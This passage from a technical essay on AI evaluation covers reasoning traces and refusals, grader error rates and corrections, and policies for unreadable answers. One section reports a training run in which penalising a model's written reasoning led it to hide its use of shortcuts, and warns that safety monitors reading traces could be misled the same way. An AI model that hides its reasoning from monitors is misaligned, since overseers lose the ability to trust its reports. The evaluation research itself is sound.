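They also looked for places where the thinking switched between leaning towards refusal and towards compliance. Between 15% and 34% of the traces had at least one switch. To measure the effect of a switch, they generated 100 replies from the text before it and 100 from the text after it. Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of the switches made no significant difference. About three-quarters came when at least 95% of the replies already refused or at least 95% already complied.

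Predicting a model's decision early doesn't prove that the later thinking has no effect on it, since the model could deliberate and still reach a predictable result. Comparing replies before and after a switch is a more direct test, although cutting off the reasoning can itself disturb the model. So a sentence such as "I should refuse this" in the thinking doesn't establish that the model refused.

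### Is harmful thinking a harmful output?

One view is that a model should not be penalized for considering harm before it refuses. A model often has to think through what a request would involve before it can see the danger, and a trace that does this and ends in refusal records a good decision. Marking it as a failure is like grading the running example on option B, which the model raised and then rejected. The results of Ri and colleagues support this view as far as the model's decision is concerned, because what the thinking seems to favour often has little effect on the reply.

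The opposing view is that harmful text counts as output wherever it appears. Wu and colleagues give the example of a trace that describes ways to hide a prohibited item from airport security, followed by a reply that refuses to help. Anyone who can read the trace has the information, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its thinking. OpenAI advises developers not to show users the raw thinking of its gpt-oss models, but this reduces exposure only where developers follow the advice.

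The second view is convincing when a trace contains usable detail and someone other than the evaluator can see it. If Dana can open the assistant's thinking, "six in the garden" spoils the surprise even if the reply firmly refuses. The view is much less convincing when the trace says only that the file is private. A single safe-or-unsafe label can't separate these cases. The labels in *HarmThoughts* come closer because they distinguish acknowledging a risk from supplying harmful detail, but automatic classifiers do worst on such fine distinctions.

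An evaluator can report separately whether the reply refused, whether the model made a forbidden tool call, and whether the thinking contained harmful detail that a user could read. A single verdict would give the same score to a model whose thinking only discussed a harmful action and a model that carried it out.

Even careful labeling of a model's reasoning depends on the model writing down what it is doing, and training can change whether it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty on the model's written reasoning hid its use of shortcuts.

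The run concerned shortcuts on tasks rather than harmful requests, but penalising harmful thoughts might have the same effect. If a developer trained a model with a penalty whenever a guardrail flagged its thinking, the model might write fewer harmful thoughts in its traces without behaving more safely. An evaluator who read only the traces would then mistakenly record an improvement in safety.

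## What extraction errors do to scores, rankings and safety rates

A grader's mistakes can make a safety rate wrong even when the model hides nothing. The size of the effect on a published figure depends on two error rates, and the calculation is the same for accuracy and safety.

### Two error rates and one score

Let p be a model's true accuracy, the share of its responses with a correct final answer. Let f be the share of correct responses that the grader marks wrong, and g the share of wrong responses that it marks right. Correct responses make up a share p of the total, and a fraction 1 − f of them earn their point. Wrong responses make up the remaining 1 − p, and a fraction g of them earn a point they don't deserve. Adding the two groups gives

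observed score = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g

Misreadings, failed matches and extraction failures that count as errors all raise f. Extraction rules usually have a small g, because a misreading rarely makes a wrong response count as right. A lenient judge model can have a large g.

Suppose a grader has different error rates for two models:

| Model | True accuracy p | f | g | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
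| X | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.72 + 0.002 = 0.722 |
| Y | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.7425 + 0.0025 = 0.745 |

Extraction errors can reverse a ranking. If model X answers 80% of questions correctly and model Y answers 75%, but the grader rejects a tenth of X's correct responses and only a hundredth of Y's, X scores 72% and Y scores 74.25%. This could happen if X usually boxed its answers and the extraction rule searched for a closing phrase. Real rankings have changed when evaluators replaced the grader, as on the Open LLM Leaderboard. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) reports that small changes to a test, such as a different way of selecting the answer, moved models by up to eight places.

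The two error rates can also differ between versions of one model. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared two ways of compressing the intermediate results that a model stores while it generates text. One method seemed better under a strict rule that required the phrase "The answer is", but that rule found no answer in 227 test outputs from one method and 256 from the other. Under a rule that took the last number in the same outputs, the two methods had 816 and 818 correct answers.

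If the error rates are the same for both models, the models keep their order but the gap between their scores shrinks, because the observed difference is the true difference multiplied by 1 − f − g. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a judge with f = 0.1 and g = 0.3. This judge gives a model with a true accuracy of 90% a score of 84%, and one with a true accuracy of 50% a score of 60%, so a 40-point lead is measured as 24 points. The score is too high when p is below g / (f + g), which is 75% here, and too low when p is above it.

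### Correcting the score

Solving the formula for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

p = (observed score − g) / (1 − f − g)

For model X this is 0.712 / 0.89 = 0.80, and for model Y it is 0.735 / 0.98 = 0.75, so X now correctly ranks above Y.

The correction works only if f + g is less than 1. When f + g equals 1, the observed score equals g whatever the model's accuracy, and the formula divides by zero. The evaluator also has to estimate f and g, normally by having people label a separate sample of responses. Errors in those estimates can push the corrected score below 0 or above 1.

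The hardest condition to meet is that f and g must be right for the responses being corrected. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured GPT-5.4's error rates on 164 pairs of items from scientific reviews, then used those rates to correct the model's verdicts on 65,704 pairs, assuming the rates were constant. Lee and colleagues show that rates measured on one set of responses can be used on another if the judge's verdict depends only on whether a response is correct. Extraction rules break this condition because whether they can extract an answer also depends on how the model formats it.

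Correcting every model's score with the same pair of error rates can make a comparison worse. If an evaluator used Y's rates for both models in the example above, the corrected scores would be 72.7% for X and 75% for Y. A shared correction divides the observed gap by 1 − f − g, so it can widen a false lead but never reverse it.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case on MMLU-Pro's biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but with Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma scored 12.7 points lower than Qwen. A correction that assumed the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33.0 points. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's responses, for which 1 − f − g was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's.

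Using separate error rates for each model removed the false result but left a margin of error from −64 to +53 points. Another method, PPI++, did better. It starts with the model's accuracy on a sample of its responses labelled by people, then adjusts that figure by the difference between the judge's scores on the whole test and on the sample. The adjustment gets less weight when the judge is worse. PPI++ put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true lead.

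These judges were less accurate than the better ones described earlier, which had a reference answer to work from. But Fiedler also found a problem on mathematics questions, where the judge was more accurate and its error rates did not clearly differ between the models. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, even though the two models were practically tied.

### Rare violations

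The formula also applies to safety rates if p is the share of runs with a violation, f the share of violations that the judge misses and g the share of harmless runs that it flags. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of runs, and the judge misses 20% of the violations and flags 2% of the harmless runs. In 10,000 runs, this gives:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 80 | 20 | 100 |
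| No violation | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

The judge reports a violation rate of 2.78%, almost three times the true rate, even though it misses a fifth of the violations. About 71% of the runs it flags are harmless. False alarms outnumber correct flags because there are 99 times as many harmless runs as violations.

The same false alarms can hide an improvement. If new training halved the true rate to 0.5%, the reported rate would fall only to 2.39%. An agent that never broke the rule would still appear to break it in 2% of runs.

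*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of agents that remember earlier tasks, compared a judge's verdicts with human labels for 855 pairs of requests and responses. The judge caught 61 of 62 breaches of confidentiality but also raised 95 false alarms, so it reported a rate of 18.2% when the true rate was 7.3%. Breaches of authorisation were about as common, but the judge raised only 26 false alarms for them and reported a rate of 9.5% instead of 7.5%.

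The judge's error rates also varied with the setting. When any kind of violation counted, the judge wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless responses in tasks based on Enron emails, but about 29% in tasks set in a made-up university registrar's office. An evaluator who used the false-alarm rate from the Enron tasks to correct the registrar results would remove almost none of the bias.

False alarms matter less when violations are common. The rules in Cartagena and Teixeira's study flagged 3.8% of legitimate runs. That error rate would hardly change the result for a model that makes forbidden calls in half its runs, but it could account for much of a measured violation rate near 5%.

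*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for customer-transaction agents that reported a violation rate of 0% for a batch of conversations, although it recognised only about a fifth of the kinds of failure that people had found. If the judge raises no false alarms, the correction divides zero by 1 − f, so the result is still zero however many violations the judge misses. The study concludes that, without independent human data, a reported rate of zero sets no limit on the true rate.

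Finding zero violations gives some information when the judge's miss rate has been measured. If a judge is known to catch 20% of violations and flags none in 1,000 independent runs, the true violation rate is probably below about 1.5%. Without a measured miss rate, the same zero could come from a judge that never flags anything.

### Why a larger test doesn't remove the bias

Evaluators who study rare failures need many runs for a different reason: the number of labelled runs needed for a given relative precision is inversely proportional to the failure rate, as *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) explains. Comparing the rare failures of two models in that study would have taken a few hundred thousand runs.

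More runs reduce the random variation in the observed rate, but they don't change f or g. In the example with a true rate of 1%, 10,000 runs give an observed rate of 2.78% with a margin of error of about 0.3 points. A million runs shrink the margin to 0.03 points, but the observed rate stays around 2.78%, so the larger test excludes the true rate even more firmly.

The size of the human-labelled sample limits how precise a correction can be. If people check 500 harmless runs and find that the judge flagged ten, that suggests a false-alarm rate of 2%, but the real rate could easily be 1% or 3%. The corrected violation rate would be 2.3% with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and slightly below zero with a rate of 3%. Reducing the margin of error to half a percentage point would take nearly 5,000 labelled harmless runs, however many other runs the judge had marked.

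To make better use of a labelling budget, Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten examples of each kind, then labelling more of the kind that contributes most to the uncertainty. When violations are rare, most of the additional labels go to harmless runs, because the miss rate affects only a small part of the total.

### Policies for missing answers

When a program finds no answer, the evaluator can count the item as wrong, leave it out, guess or try again. Suppose a test has 100 questions with ten options each. A model answers 90% of the 60 easy questions correctly and 40% of the 40 hard ones, so its accuracy is 70%. The program can't read 20 of the answers. The result depends on the policy and on which answers are missing:

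| Policy | Missing answers spread evenly (%) | All missing answers from hard questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 56 | 62 |
| Leave out | 70 | 77.5 |
| Guess among ten options | 58 | 64 |

Leaving out the missing answers gives the right score if they are a random sample, but too high a score if they come from the hard questions. They often do come from harder questions. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues report that their extraction rule failed on 0.3% of Llama-3 8B's responses to an easy science test and 25.2% of its responses to GPQA. But for the smallest EuroLLM model, the rule failed more often on the easy test (98.7%) than on GPQA (83.0%).

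Counting missing answers as wrong keeps the number of questions the same for every model. *JMed48k* (2026), a set of Japanese medical licensing questions, does this so that a model can't raise its score by declining the difficult ones. But the policy can also count sensible responses as errors. When the researchers removed the pictures from some questions, GPT-5 models sometimes returned an empty answer and explained that the figure was missing.

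*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) defends leaving out unreadable responses by arguing that the models are at fault, not the extraction program. The model gave contradictory answers in 47% of the failures and produced faulty text, such as endlessly repeated characters, in 22%. But this is a reason to count the responses as wrong, since a model that contradicts itself has not answered the question.

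The choice between these two policies can change the conclusion of an experiment. Rabern, Mondorf and Plank (2026), in *LogicSkills*, trained a small Llama model to translate sentences into logical formulas and to find counterexamples, then tested whether it had become better at judging arguments. Its accuracy fell from 36.7% to 21.3% when responses that chose no conclusion counted as wrong. The share of responses that chose one had fallen from 97.3% to 61.0%, because the trained model often copied out the options or repeated the same steps without choosing. Among the responses that did choose a conclusion, accuracy fell only from 37.7% to 35.0%, which is little evidence that the model had become worse at judging arguments.

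Choosing at random when an answer is missing raises the score, on average, by the share of missing answers divided by the number of options. If 20% are missing, this adds two points with ten options and five points with four. The original MMLU-Pro paper justifies its random choice as a way to ensure that every question has an answer. But a missing answer then scores higher on average than a wrong one. In their own version, Nowak and colleagues still choose at random if a model produces no answer.

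An evaluator can give each invalid response the chance score, which has the same average effect as choosing an answer at random but adds no random variation. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) gave 0.25 points for each invalid response to a four-option question, because its unusual prompts had probably confused the models. The researchers also repeated every experiment with invalid responses counted as wrong, and their conclusions stayed the same.

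When evaluators can't extract an answer, they can reread the saved response with more permissive patterns, which gives the model no second attempt, or they can ask the model again. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of cultural norms, did both, asking again only about responses that were still unreadable after the rereading. Asking again recovered none of the answers, so those items stayed "UNKNOWN". The problem was small, because 17 of the 21 models had no unreadable responses.

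Retrying a question is fair when a server fails, because the failure has nothing to do with the model's answer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks, found that some companies hosting open models returned empty responses or cut responses off before the token limit. When it compared these companies, it retried each affected question up to three times before counting it as failed, because it was partly measuring reliability. For its public benchmark results, it normally resolves such errors before reporting a score. Retrying is less fair when the model gave no answer, because a model that answered wrongly gets no second attempt.

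Why an answer is missing therefore matters more than the fact that it is missing. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a reliability test of 18 models, separates wrong answers from refusals, responses cut off at the token limit and harness errors, and counts only wrong answers as model errors. This is too generous for some cut-off responses, since a model that repeats itself until it runs out of tokens has failed the task. Because the categories are separate, readers can apply a stricter rule.

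### Checking extraction separately from correctness

To audit extraction, an evaluator checks whether the recorded answer matches the model's final answer, even if that answer is wrong. A human reader should see the question and the full response but not the reference answer, and should write down the model's answer before seeing what the program extracted. Comparing the two gives the rates of extraction failure and misreading. To estimate f and g, the evaluator also needs people to judge which responses are correct, and must then compare the grader's verdicts with those judgments separately for correct and incorrect responses.

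Published audits differ in how they drew their samples and how much people read. Rabern and colleagues audited the GPT-4o extractor they used for *LogicSkills*. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked a Qwen model that extracted and graded answers to factual questions. *FDE-Bench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had a harder task because its agents delivered files, such as production schedules, that extractor models had to convert for scoring.

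| Audit | Sample | Read by people | Faithful extractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabern and colleagues | 100 responses, balanced across tasks | 15 | 98–99% |
| Xi and colleagues | 200 responses, from 8 sets of model outputs and 4 datasets | 44 | 99.5% |
| Li and colleagues | 120 runs, with extra runs that had recorded problems | 120, by two experts | 93.3% and 91.0% |

Rabern and colleagues had GPT-4o look for unfaithful extractions among the 100 responses. It flagged five, and a person read those and ten of the others. Only one was a clear error, in which the model had revised part of its answer and the extractor kept the old version. Three of the other flagged responses contradicted themselves. Because GPT-4o was checking its own extractions, it could have missed the same revision twice, and ten unflagged responses are too few to rule that out. If a fifth of the unflagged extractions had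 been wrong, a random sample of ten would still have contained no errors about one time in ten.

Xi and colleagues used string matching to find suspicious cases, which avoids having a model check itself. A person read the 34 flagged cases and ten others, and found one extraction error. The extractor had returned nothing for a response that stated "Singapore Island, 55", where 55 was the model's confidence. Ten other empty results were right, because the models had output some form of "I don't know". String matching is weak at detecting the opposite error, in which the extractor returns an answer that appears in the response but is later retracted, because the words could still match. The prompt also required a marker before the final answer, so the result may not hold for responses without one.

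The sample for *FDE-Bench* deliberately included more runs with known problems, so its lower figures don't mean that its extraction was worse. Such a sample reveals more about how extraction fails, but the evaluator has to reweight it to estimate the overall rate. Suppose 5% of all runs have a recorded problem, and extraction is faithful in 60% of those runs and 99% of the rest. A sample split equally between the two groups would give 79.5%, although the rate for all runs is about 97%. Li and colleagues' reweighted estimate is 97.9%.

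Their two experts disagreed on about one run in twelve, and nobody settled the disagreements, so the estimate is less certain than its decimal place makes it look. Li and colleagues also had up to five models extract each file, and recorded a score only when at least three models agreed on it. Only 110 of 12,820 extraction attempts failed outright. They point out that agreement among the models doesn't prove that the extraction preserved every decision in the file.

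Reading a random sample in full is simpler and easier to interpret. For *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, people checked 500 responses sampled across tasks and model families. The program had extracted an answer from 98.7%, and the rate of false extractions was 0.9%. A sample still leaves some uncertainty, because one error in 200 randomly chosen responses is compatible with a true error rate of almost 3%, which is larger than many gaps between leading models.

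### Publishing a strict and a tolerant score

An evaluator can show how much format affects scores by grading the same responses with a strict grader and a format-tolerant one. For its published results, MedVision, a benchmark in which models measure features of medical images, accepts only answers inside answer tags. According to MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing*, a second model then rereads every response, and the benchmark produces a second report alongside the first.

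The rules for this second model keep it from answering the question itself. It sees neither the image nor the correct measurement, and it must quote the sentence that contains the answer. A program then finds that quotation in the original response and reads the numbers from there, so the results can't include a number that the tested model never wrote.

| Task | Responses | Readable with strict rule (%) | Readable after rereading (%) |
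|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour or lesion size | 43,938 | 77.0 | 89.7 |
| Angle or distance | 37,080 | 73.8 | 90.1 |
| Detection | 415,278 | 93.4 | 98.4 |

MedVision's "success" percentages are the shares of responses with a readable answer, whether or not it is correct. For Llama-3.2-11B on tumour and lesion tasks, the share rose from 14.5% in the strict report to 97.9%. The strict report made the model look almost incapable of the task, although it nearly always gave a measurement of some kind.

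The second model can add answers that the strict rule missed but can't change any that the rule found. This protects the published figures, but if the strict rule extracts the wrong answer, both reports contain the error. MedVision therefore also reports how often the second model and the rule agree when both extract an answer. About 0.4% of responses remain undetermined because the rule failed and the second model's output was unusable.

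The two scores can also differ widely for current models. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a linguistics competition for AI systems, compares answers with the reference by position, so one missing line can make all the later answers in a row count as wrong. Light repairs, such as removing item labels, raised GLM-5.2's score from 30.5 to 45.0 and Claude Opus's from 61.0 to 75.1, but did not raise the scores of models that already followed the format.

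Evaluators disagree about which score to treat as the main result. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) uses the strict score and turns to the tolerant one only to explain failures. It also reports how often the strict program found no answer. *Script Fragmentation and Format* (2025), which compares models in English and Bengali, uses a judge model's score as its estimate of ability. It also reports the strict score and the share of responses that don't begin with a valid answer, to show how much of the gap between the languages comes from format.

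The true accuracy usually lies between the strict and tolerant scores. It can fall below the strict score if the strict grader accepts more than a few wrong answers, or above the tolerant score if the tolerant grader rejects more than a few correct ones. For example, a tolerant grader that takes the last number in a response can reject a correct answer when another number follows it.

Fiedler recommends that evaluators who use a judge model publish both of its error rates with margins of error, and state whether they corrected the scores and whether they measured the rates separately for each model tested. A comparison should also report how much the judge's accuracy differs between the models. Lee and colleagues add that the margin of error on a corrected score should include uncertainty from the human-labelled sample as well as from the test.

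Evaluators should also publish the responses and the extracted answers, because rerunning a judge may not reproduce its verdicts. MedVision found that its second model's output varied between runs even with identical settings and hardware, and advises releasing the saved output. If the error rates are high or differ clearly between models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than looking for the correction that gives the most favourable result.
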